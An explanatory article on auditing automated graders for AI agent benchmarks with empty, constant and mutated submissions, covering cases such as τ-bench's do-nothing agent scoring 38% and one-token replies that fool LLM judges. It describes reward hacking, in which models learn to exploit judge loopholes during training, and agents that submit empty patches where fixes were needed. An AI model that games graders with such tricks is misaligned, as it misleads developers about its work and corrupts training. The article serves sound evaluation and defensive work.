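# Testing automated graders with empty, trivial, wrong and mutated submissions

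## What a grader is and what a test submission can prove

A grader is the program or model that decides whether an AI agent's work passes. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a booking system. The submission is the work being graded, which may be an answer, a patch, a file, or the state in which the agent leaves a database. Graders are mostly ordinary software and have the same kinds of bugs. The direct way to find those bugs is to run the grader on submissions already known to be correct or incorrect and check whether its verdicts match. A submission made only for this purpose is called a probe.

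### Three graders

The most familiar graders run unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and check whether it returns the expected result. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, uses this method. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and submits a patch, a set of edits to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. The first group fails on the unrepaired code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second checks that features that worked before still work. The grader accepts the patch only if every test in both groups passes.

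Other graders check what the agent changed and ignore what it says. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. This requires a record of what the database should contain, which usually comes from the task's reference solution, a solution assumed to be correct. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes one such benchmark, in which the grader resets the database, replays the reference solution on it and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, as the standard for comparison. τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and bank customers, also compares final database states.

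The third example has no fixed rule for reaching the verdict. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, one language model judges the answers to all 500 tasks by checking each answer against a list of factual claims. The judge's instructions include a tolerance of five percent for numbers, but whether it applies that tolerance has to be tested. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited this judge and the graders of five other benchmarks, and much of what follows relies on their method.

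### Why a wrong verdict costs twice

A faulty grader can make a benchmark score wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computations, before a researcher at Anthropic found, among other problems, that the grader marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive program around the model, the score was 95%. Because the two changes came together, it is unclear how much of the increase came from fixing the grader. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some of its tests reject working code, and others accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI uses such scores in decisions about safety and release. NIST, the US standards agency, also points out that loopholes make comparisons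 unfair to models that do the task as intended.

Reinforcement learning uses the grader's verdict as the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn it more likely. If a bug in the grader rewards wrong attempts, the model can learn to repeat them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model doesn't need to see the grader's code for this to happen, because repeated rewards are enough. Tests are also used to select examples for models to imitate, so wrong solutions that pass end up in the training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked at 873 patches from an open coding agent's training set. All had passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and the study ran them alongside it. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4%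 and 10.5%, and no human checked the labels.

The harm such errors do to training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong passes that the model can trigger at will can stall or wreck it. In one controlled experiment they cite, training with a grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced true accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, leaky unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

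### Two error rates

A submission either meets the task or does not, and the grader either passes it or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Submission meets the task** | correct pass | false reject |
| **Submission does not meet the task** | false accept | correct fail |

The false accept rate is the fraction of wrong test submissions that the grader passes. The false reject rate is the fraction of correct test submissions that it fails.

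Suppose a tester runs 50 probes, 40 wrong and 10 right. The grader passes 6 of the wrong ones and fails 1 of the right ones. Its false accept rate is 6/40, or 15%, and its false reject rate is 1/10, or 10%. The share of passes that are undeserved is a separate figure, here 6 out of 15, or 40%, and it depends on the mix of wrong and right probes the tester chose.

Suppose the same grader scores two agents on 100 tasks, and its error rates carry over to their work. An agent that truly solves 20 tasks gets 18 deserved passes and 12 undeserved ones, so it scores 30. An agent that solves 60 gets 54 and 6, so it scores 60, because the errors happen to cancel. The true gap of 40 points has shrunk to 30, a factor of 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.75, or one minus both error rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this factor J and bases its analysis of training with noisy rewards on it. The noise mainly changes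 how long learning takes while J is above zero, but training makes the model worse when J is below zero. That result assumes that errors fall at random, so it offers little reassurance about errors of the "python" kind.

Real figures can look much better than those in the example. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 200 cases, half meant to be right and half wrong, with two false accepts and two false rejects, or 2.0% each. Human annotators disagreed with 2% of the original labels, or about four cases. The grader made as many errors, so without the human check, the original labels would have made the measured error rates very unreliable.

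The false reject rate is the share of correct submissions that a grader rejects, so it is unknown if nobody tested a correct submission. Ray prints "N/A" in that case. One set of probes in *Bounded Loops* (2026) held 38 edits, all of them adversarial. The paper's table lists false rejects for that set as "not measured" rather than 0, because the set had no correct submissions to reject.

The type of grader is only a rough guide to the direction of its errors. Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly reject right answers in unexpected formats, while unit tests and model judges tend to err towards accepting. But one model-based grader in their survey passed only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones. They attribute the direction of a grader's errors to what it checks and who built it.

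### What one verdict proves

Most evidence about graders can show that a grader is defective but not that it is sound. If a grader passes a patch that leaves the fault in place, it does not reliably reject wrong work, however many other wrong patches it rejects. If it rejects a thousand wrong patches, that shows only that it rejects those thousand.

One correct submission that fails is enough to prove that a grader rejects some correct work, even if other correct submissions pass. In a SWE-bench Verified task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A patch can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it gives the function another name. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It had picked tasks that its o3 model did not consistently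 solve, so that share is weak evidence about the other 362.

Testing a grader without finding a false accept puts an upper bound on its false accept rate, but a loose one. *Bounded Loops* had no false accepts among its 38 adversarial edits, and the 95% upper bound on the rate was still 9.2%. Under the Wilson interval, which it used, zero false accepts in *n* tries give a bound of about 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), so getting below 1% takes about 380 tries without one. Even this bound is optimistic, because the formula treats the probes as a random sample of the wrong work the grader will meet, when in fact people devise them. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their checks as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a grader's verdicts.

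A test submission proves a defect in the grader only if the submission is really wrong, which is easy to be sure of when it is blank and harder when it is a plausible patch. Rajan asked a model for patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, but did not show it the reference solution. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 turned out to be the reference fix, which only comparison with the reference revealed. The verdict must also be repeatable. The MCP-Atlas judge gave a different verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when Zhang and colleagues gave it the same input twice. For every mismatch, they decide by hand whether the grader or the test submission is at fault, which is called adjudication.

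### Why the reference solution goes first

If a grader's environment is broken, say by a missing library, its tests may crash on every submission. The grader will then reject the blank submission and every wrong answer, so its false accept rate will be zero and it will look flawless. Running the reference solution first catches this, because the reference should pass but will fail.

Zhang and colleagues tried to run the reference solutions of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On their setup, 22 solutions failed the official tests, 10 produced no verdict, and one task's environment did not build. They call these 33 cases staging failures and exclude them because such failures are not evidence about the grader, which might work perfectly on its makers' machines.

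*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports a fault in its test runner that was discovered only after the experiment. The runner called every test without arguments, so any test that needed them crashed on every program, including the reference. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 tests dismissed as invalid.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes outcome validity, where a pass truly indicates success, from task validity, where an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. The score alone may not show which of the two is missing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits recorded failures on web-task benchmarks. In WebArena, the grader had wrongly rejected 21.7% of them. In AssistantBench, 21.7% came from broken tasks, with causes including dead search engines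 and CAPTCHA walls. These problems need different repairs. In training, a broken setup that returns zero reward also penalises the model for failing a task that nobody could have completed, so *LEGO-RL* (2026) recommends reporting it as a setup failure instead.

Faults around the grader can also cause false passes. The database grader in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* replays the reference solution and does not restore the agent's database afterwards. Its own verdict is correct, but a program that later rescores the episode reads the reference's data instead of the agent's, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye gets a pass.

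If the reference solution passes, that shows that the environment works and that the grader accepts at least one submission. It does not show that the reference is right. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, are wrong. If the grader builds its standard by replaying the reference, the reference will match that standard even if it is wrong.

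### Running a grader and reading it

Another way to look for defects is to read the grader's code. Zhang and colleagues hold that reading the code cannot establish whether a grader is reliable, and their audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task, allows a comparison between reading code and running test submissions. A language model read about 43,000 lines of code for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers then turned 70 suspicions into submissions and ran them, which confirmed 36 defects and ruled out 2. Another 1 failed to run, and 31 stayed undecided because the reference solution itself did not get full marks.

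The filtered reading was nearly always right when execution gave an answer, so it is a good way to decide which probes to write. But execution confirmed defects in only 27 tasks, and the count reaches 62 only by including suspicions that nobody has tested by execution. Reading is less useful for a model judge, because a reader can inspect the judge's instructions but not how it judges a submission.

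### The families of probe

The probe that takes the least work is the no-op, which leaves the starting state unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Constant answers and placeholders take little more work, since the same reply or stub can serve for many tasks. Deliberately wrong answers have to be collected or written for each task. Mutation testing makes one small change at a time to the reference solution and checks whether the grader detects it. The most laborious probes come from red-team agents, which are told to get a pass without doing the task.

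These families mostly detect false accepts. Finding false rejects requires correct variants, which are right answers that differ in form from the reference. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows why they are needed. The team logged 28 defects in their own graders, of which 24 were false rejects, and had first blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

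## Empty submissions and agents that do nothing

To run the no-op probe, the tester starts the task, does nothing, runs the grader and expects a fail. The form of the no-op depends on the grader's input. On SWE-bench Verified it is an empty patch, on Terminal-Bench it is a container in which no command has run, and on a customer-service benchmark it is an agent that ends the conversation without replying or calling a tool. No model takes part, so the probe uses no tokens and takes only the time needed to set up and grade the task. By comparison, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repairs to live software, reports an average of 4.0 million tokens per agent attempt.

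Some tasks start with placeholder code, so an agent that does nothing still submits a program. Zhang and colleagues describe one from TB-Science, a set of scientific command-line tasks, that asks for a program to locate damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment already contains a program with the right function name, which returns the centre of the plate for every input. A grader that checked only whether the answer was a point on the plate would pass it. The official tests, which fail it, run the program on seven hidden inspections of damaged plates, allow an error of at most 2 cm, and include a check for this placeholder.

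### Fail first, then pass

A grader that crashes on every submission also fails the no-op, so the fail-then-pass condition uses the reference solution as well. The grader must fail the starting state and pass the state the reference solution produces. SWE-bench applies the same condition to each test in its first group. Each combination of verdicts on the no-op and the reference solution points to different faults.

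| Starting state | After the reference solution | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | The grader can tell at least one right state from one wrong one |
| passes | passes | The grader passes everything, the fault is missing from the starting state, or the right outcome is no change |
| fails | fails | The environment is broken, the reference is wrong, or the grader is too strict |
| passes | fails | The reference breaks something that worked before, or a check is the wrong way round |

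Fu and colleagues require the condition for all 20 of their tasks. Each task deploys an application on a cluster, injects a fault, and measures latency and errors under traffic for 180 seconds after the agent stops. Some of the faults develop only after deployment. If such a fault had not appeared before grading, or disappeared when the grader restarted the affected service, the system would look healthy and an agent that did nothing would pass. The no-op run shows whether the fault persists when nobody repairs it.

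Fu and colleagues also compare their benchmark with 12 others on operations work, and list only their own as checking tasks both ways. They classified the benchmarks themselves and gave the same mark to those that skipped the check and those that don't mention it, so the comparison is better evidence of whether a check was reported than of whether it was done.

A grader can easily reject a submission that does nothing and still accept wrong work. Zhang and colleagues ran each probe three times on 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The no-op failed every time on 138 of them, and the other two tasks gave unstable verdicts. It also failed on all 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science that had a working environment and reference solution. Yet on nine of those 72, the official tests accepted an altered version of the reference's result that broke a task requirement.

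### How silence scored 38% on τ-bench

The best-known no-op result comes from τ-bench, where an empty agent scored 38% on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues published the result in July 2025 and traced it to how the benchmark defines success. As in τ²-bench, the grader compares final databases, and on some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for required text.

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking, see that the rules forbid a refund, and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that returns immediately. If the task has no required text, the grader checks only the database. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, and the do-nothing agent passes them all.

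The do-nothing agent also passes the same tasks on every attempt. τ-bench measures consistency with pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. A real agent's score can't rise as *k* grows, and it usually falls. The do-nothing agent's score stays at 38% for any *k*, so a stricter test of reliability usually makes doing nothing look better compared with a real agent.

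An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the same tasks. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025), a co-author of the paper, says that an agent that does nothing also outscores o4-mini-high, a later OpenAI model, though the talk's summary lists the model as o3-mini.

The set has 50 tasks, according to Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, so the do-nothing agent passed 19 and GPT-4o passed about one and a half fewer. This gap is small, and the bigger problem is that the 35% score doesn't show which tasks GPT-4o passed. All or none of its passes could have come from the 19 tasks that need no change, so its success rate on the 31 tasks that do need a change could be anything from zero to about 56%.

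In *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues explain the fault but describe no repair for τ-bench. On their project's website, they invite others to contribute fixes for the flaws they found. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, later incorporated a broad set of community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, but Zhang and colleagues still found no-op passes when they audited the successor benchmark.

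The last item of UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* asks developers to report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues list τ-bench as the lesson behind this item. They scored ten benchmarks on it and gave credit only to GAIA, which had reported the results of a search engine. In their example of good reporting, written for a benchmark of database queries called BIRD, they state that a do-nothing agent scores 0%. Getting this figure takes one run of the benchmark without a model, and such a run would have exposed the τ-bench problem at release.

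### The 24 tasks in τ²-bench

In their November 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues ran a no-op agent on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. It got full marks on 23 of them, or about 16%. All 23 are airline tasks, and they make up 46% of the airline domain if τ²-bench has kept the 50 airline tasks of its predecessor. The reference solutions of 24 airline tasks never alter the database, so a no-op passes the database comparison on all of them. The benchmark can also check whether the agent made certain expected calls, but that check does not count toward the score on these 24 tasks. The only other check searches the agent's messages for required information, and 23 of the 24 tasks require none.

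The audit does not list the tasks by number, but a record in *tau2 bench*, a documentation page for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, fits the audit's description. A customer named Raj Sanchez wants to cancel reservation Q69X3R. According to the task's entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the task is about a customer who says that someone has already approved the cancellation, although the booking is more than 24 hours old and the rules do not allow it. The reference solution consists of two calls, one to fetch the customer's details and one to fetch the reservation's. The list of information that the agent must give the customer is empty. The record also contains an instruction for a model judge, "Agent should not approve the cancellation", but no task in the benchmark counts such instructions towards the reward.

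The two reference calls only read the database, so they leave it in its starting state. An agent that looks up the booking and refuses to cancel it leaves the same state and passes. An agent that never answers also passes. For the same reason, an agent passes if it makes no calls but tells Sanchez that the cancellation has gone through, which is arguably the worst possible reply. The agent fails only if it cancels the reservation or changes something else in the database.

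The task does catch an agent that gives in to the customer's pressure and wrongly cancels. But Zhang and colleagues are right that the grader gives the same result to a correct run and to an agent that does nothing. A pass means that the agent did no damage to the database, but it doesn't show that the agent handled the request well.

### Faults in the task and faults in the grading code

The comparison code for the Sanchez task is correct, so changing it would not help. The fault is in the task's record, which gives the code nothing else to check. WebArena has a similar problem with a different cause. The right answer to some of its questions is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge accepts an empty reply to them. Here the judge has enough information to fail the reply, because the agent is supposed to say something and the reply is empty.

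Zhu and colleagues classify the fault inconsistently, though the classification matters little if the tester knows which file to edit. In their text, τ-bench is an example of poor task validity because an agent passes without knowing any ticketing rules. Their scorecard, however, gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts the points under outcome validity because some tasks have an empty expected answer. For WebArena, where a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of tasks, the scorecard counts those passes against task validity.

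A tester can usually find out why a no-op agent passes by comparing the state before and after the reference solution. If the reference solution changes nothing, the task needs another kind of evidence, and the fix belongs in the task's record. If it does change something, either the grader ignores the part of the state that changed, or the starting state already met the requirement, as it would if an injected fault never took effect.

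### When leaving things alone is right

A benchmark could avoid all of this by requiring every no-op to fail, as Fu and colleagues do, but it would then have no tasks in which changing nothing is correct. Agents will meet such tasks in real work, such as a request for a refund that the rules forbid or a report of a bug that someone has already fixed. ORCA-bench, one of the benchmarks in their comparison, asks agents to diagnose recorded incidents, and 195 of its 1,079 tasks contain no fault. Its agents submit a written diagnosis, so a grader can distinguish a correct "nothing is wrong" from an empty submission. It can't do so from the τ²-bench database, which is the same whether an agent correctly decided to change nothing or simply did nothing.

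Real agents also do nothing when they should act. The ETH SRI Lab, a research group in Zurich, gave agents bugs that an earlier agent had tried and failed to fix, and told them to fix the bug or abstain if it was already resolved. Every case still needed a fix, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted an empty patch 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 94% of the time. A benchmark made up only of no-change tasks would mark that behaviour as correct. Tasks where nothing should change therefore need counterparts where something should, ideally with nearly the same request. If the Sanchez task had a counterpart in which the booking was a few hours old and the rules allowed the cancellation, an agent that did nothing could pass only one of the two. This approach requires writing and checking a second task for every refusal.

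Designers can also require the agent to give a reason. τ²-bench already has a field for required information, so the Sanchez task could require the reply to mention the 24-hour limit without new grading code. But the grader would look for exact text, so it would reject an agent that wrote "more than a day ago". It would also accept an agent that mentioned the limit and approved the cancellation anyway.

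A model judge handles varied wording better and could apply the instruction that the record already contains. But judges also make errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the MCP-Atlas judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of 500 tasks, and a refusal is nearly always a paraphrase. The WebArena judge passed empty replies. A tester who adds a judge to stop no-op passes therefore has to rerun the no-op on the new grader.

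The grader could also require evidence that the agent consulted the records. For the Sanchez task, it would count the two lookup calls. Zhu and colleagues similarly advise developers to measure the process as well as the outcome. This check fails an agent that does nothing, and it takes little work to add where the benchmark already has a check for expected calls. But it can wrongly reject an agent that reaches the same facts by another route, and it passes an agent that makes both calls and never answers the customer. It also depends on the reference solution containing lookups. EvalScope shows a second τ²-bench task in which the agent should refuse a cancellation and the list of reference actions is empty, so someone would first have to decide which records a careful agent needs to read.

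Logs of what an agent said and did are easier to fake than a database, so Zhang and colleagues grade from the database wherever they can and use the log only for requirements that the database cannot show. This suits refusals well, since the database shows only that the agent did not give in. A designer can also make a refusal leave a record in the database. In one of the banking tasks, for instance, checking a customer's identity creates a record, and the grader fails a run that lacks it. An airline task could similarly require the agent to log each refused request, but it would then also measure whether the agent follows a logging rule, which may have little to do with its judgement about refunds.

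Developers can leave the tasks as they are and publish the no-op score as a floor. This takes little work and warns readers, but it does not correct the grade on any individual task. Subtracting the floor from an agent's score does not work, because a real agent can fail tasks that a no-op agent passes. GPT-4o's score of 35%, for example, would become minus 3%. Separate scores for tasks that need a change and tasks that do not would be more informative. Publishing a floor does not help in reinforcement learning, because the model would still be rewarded for doing nothing on the tasks that a no-op agent passes.

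The remaining choice is to drop the tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did. They needed verdicts reliable enough to judge other graders by, so losing some coverage was sensible. Dropping tasks makes less sense for a customer service benchmark, because without tasks that call for a refusal, an agent that agrees to everything looks better than it is. The benchmark also gets smaller. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks, though it removed the others for errors in grading or specification, not for no-op passes. With 26 tasks, each one is worth almost four percentage points.

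### Graders that give partial credit

If a grader awards partial credit, the tester should record the no-op's score. Suppose a grader makes ten equally weighted checks. Six test whether the agent carried out the steps of the task, and four test whether it left everything else intact. The no-op passes those four and scores 0.4. A tester who records only "fail" will miss that an agent can get 0.4 by doing nothing. An agent that completes three of the six steps and damages nothing scores 0.7. On a scale where doing nothing counts as zero, its score is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5.

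The free credit can also distort training. An agent that completes one step but damages two other things scores 0.3, less than it would have scored by doing nothing, so the reward favours inaction over a clumsy attempt. The designer may want this if the damage is serious, but it should be a deliberate choice. SWE-bench avoids the problem by failing the whole patch if any test fails. If it gave credit for the share of tests passed, an empty patch would get credit for every test of a feature that already worked.

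*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit PowerPoint files, sets a stricter standard, under which an agent that makes no progress, or only progress irrelevant to the task, should score 0. By this standard, even a score of 0.1 for a no-op reveals a defect. Testing for this also takes a second probe that makes an irrelevant edit, such as recolouring a slide the task never mentions, and it should score 0 too. In the ten-check example, the designer could meet the standard by awarding points only for the six steps and deducting for damage only from points already earned. The no-op would then score 0, and an agent that completed three steps without damage would score 0.5 without rescaling.

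## Constant answers, placeholders and content-free replies

A grader that fails every no-op may still check only that a submission exists and has the expected format. Testers can detect this by submitting correctly formatted work with no substance, such as an empty JSON object, a function that returns the same value for every input, or the same sentence in reply to every question. If such a submission passes, the grader is not checking content.

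### Graders that check only the form

Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues (2025) built FieldWorkArena, a benchmark that tests agents on factory and shop work, such as spotting safety hazards and breaches of procedure. According to the newsletter *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up*, an agent that sends an empty JSON object passes all 890 tasks, because the grader never compares the answer with the correct one. A UC Berkeley team found the flaw while auditing eight agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's agent scored about 100% on six of the eight without solving a task. The team's later audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers ten benchmarks but not FieldWorkArena, so it can't be used to check the newsletter's account.

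If the account is right, the grader gives full marks to a careful hazard report, a wrong one and an empty object, so a score on the benchmark shows only that the agent sent a reply.

A format check also has to affect the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability* (2026) describes an agent that opened a chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped, leaving an empty file. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scoring code still gave it a perfect score. A tester should therefore record the final score rather than rely on messages from individual checks.

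### A stub tested on inputs with known answers

The TB-Science task on damaged plates shows how a grader can check content without an answer key. The task starts with a stub that always returns the plate's centre. Twelve sensors sit in a ring on the plate, and each in turn sends an ultrasonic wave that the other eleven record, which gives 132 signals. Damage mainly changes the signals that pass near it, so a working method looks for the ones that changed. The agent gets one inspection of an undamaged plate and no example of damage.

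Zhang and colleagues had several coding agents, all using the same language model, write graders for this task without seeing the reference solution or the official tests. The grader from one agent, OpenCode, runs the submitted program on the undamaged inspection and on two subsets of it. These inputs contain no damage, so no location is correct, and the grader can check only that the program returns a point on the plate in time. The stub passes this grader and those from two other agents, Terminus 2 and Gemini CLI.

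Veritas, which is OpenCode with extra instructions and material for writing graders, produced a grader that simulates damage at three points on a 40 cm square plate. For each point, it adds a delayed copy of the signal to every path that runs within 2 cm, so the signals look as if the plate were damaged there. The grader chooses the points itself, so the correct answers are known, and it requires an error of at most 3 cm on each. Each point lies 5.7 cm from the centre, so the stub, which answers with the centre, fails on the first one. The reference solution finds all three.

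Other constants fail too, because the three points are at least 8 cm apart and no single answer can be within 3 cm of two points more than 6 cm apart. In general, no constant can pass a grader that includes two inputs whose right answers differ by more than twice the tolerance and requires a pass on both.

Veritas's instructions require that a submission that does nothing must fail, so it did not arrive at this unprompted. The planted damage is also simpler than real damage. The official tests use recorded experiments and a smaller tolerance, so a method could pass the Veritas grader and fail the official one. The approach also requires a task where the tester can start from an answer and build an input to match. In another of the paper's case studies, the answer can't be computed from the task's data, and the Veritas grader checks only the answer's form.

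### The best constant answer as a baseline

On multiple-choice and numeric tasks, a constant answer is sometimes right. If a submission answers "B" to every question, a working grader will pass it on the questions whose key is B. The submission's score shows how often "B" is correct in that set of tasks, and readers need it to interpret an agent's score.

For *n* tasks, let *g*ᵢ(*c*) be 1 if the grader passes the constant *c* on task *i*, and 0 if it does not. The baseline is the highest score that any constant gets:

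max over *c* of (1/*n*) Σ *g*ᵢ(*c*)

On a multiple-choice test, the best constant answer is the letter that is most often correct. Suppose that among 200 questions, the correct answer is A for 40, B for 62, C for 58 and D for 40. Always answering B scores 62/200, or 31%, while guessing at random scores 25% on average. The best constant answer can't score below 25%, because the most common of four letters must be correct for at least a quarter of the questions.

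When numeric tasks allow a tolerance, each task accepts a range of numbers, and the best constant is the one that falls in the most ranges. For example, four tasks with the answers 10, 18, 40 and 75 and a tolerance of 5 either way accept the ranges 5 to 15, 13 to 23, 35 to 45 and 70 to 80. The constant 13 passes two tasks and scores 50%, although each of the four true answers would pass only one. The best constant can be found by trying the lower end of every range, since one of these always falls in as many ranges as any other number can.

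The tester should run constant answers through the grader as well as counting how often each answer appears in the key. Wang and colleagues list weak string matching among the main flaws of WebArena, the web-task benchmark. If a grader only searches a reply for the expected word, a reply that contains both "yes" and "no" passes every yes/no question. If the more common answer makes up 55% of the key, for example, a constant reply should score at most 55%, but this one would score 100%. The extra 45 points are false accepts.

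A constant answer chosen using the answer key scores a little higher than one chosen without it. To get a fairer score, the tester can choose the constant on half the tasks and score it on the other half. In reinforcement learning, the higher score is the relevant one, because a model can learn from the rewards which answer is most common in its training tasks.

### Plain constants against model judges

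Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested judges with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. In AlpacaEval 2.0, one of the benchmarks they targeted, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's reply to each of 805 instructions with a reference model's reply and picks the better one. The researchers had ChatGPT write persuasive fixed replies, such as one stating that it meets every criterion, but these won less than 1% of comparisons.

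Plain constants did far better in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The study began with a failed training run in which a model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. These replies were openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded them. The researchers then tested ten constant replies on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers, three of them in languages other than English. For each question in five datasets, the judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and classified the reply as correct or incorrect.

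| Judge | Average false accept rate | Highest rate for any reply and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The results may differ from AlpacaEval's partly because a constant answer there has to beat a real answer shown beside it. The studies also used different judges, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

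Tests on ordinary answers would have missed this tendency to accept content-free replies. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on normal replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Results also vary a lot between datasets, so testing one reply on one dataset can easily miss the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, but on none of the general-knowledge questions.

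Zhao and colleagues tried several remedies. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's overall rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. The most effective remedy was adding 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions, labelled as incorrect, to a judge's training data. The resulting judge, Master-RM, is the last in the table, and it still agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

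### Rubrics that give credit for silence

Some judges score a reply against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a criterion can reward a reply for leaving something out. *CoCA* (2026) instructs its judge that "Apples are red" meets the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". This is a sensible reading, but it means that a reply with no content, such as a single full stop, also meets the criterion.

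An empty reply's score depends on the scoring formula. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, subtracts points for bad content and divides by the total positive points. An empty reply earns and loses nothing, so it scores 0 unless a positive criterion rewards leaving something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescored the benchmark for its analysis, turning each penalty into credit for avoiding the bad content. With *P* positive points and *N* penalty points, an empty reply would then score *N*/(*P* + *N*), which is 25% for a rubric with 30 positive points and 10 penalty points. A tester can measure this by answering every question with a full stop and recording the score.

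### Do newer judges still accept them?

*Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) reports how often open-weight judges accept 14 content-free or manipulative replies to 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems. It accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, so a tester who tried only that opener would have thought the judge nearly sound. Qwen3.8-27B, also released in 2026, accepted each reply on at most 1.5% of the problems. The prompt for both judges left out the question, so omitting it does not reliably protect a judge either.

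A newer judge can therefore be almost immune or have one very serious weakness, and a tester cannot predict which from its release year. The newest closed model in these studies is Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, so the studies are weak evidence about the closed judges in use at the end of 2026.

Lyu and colleagues use a measure called exposure to predict which weakness in a judge a model will exploit first in training. A pattern's exposure is the share of the model's replies that fit it, multiplied by the share of those replies that the judge wrongly accepts (the false accept rate). Each of their training steps uses 256 replies, so a pattern that makes up 1% of replies and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. One that makes up 5% and passes 60% of the time earns about 7.7, and should become common in the model's replies sooner. A model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of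 their 36 main training runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false accept rate in only 6.

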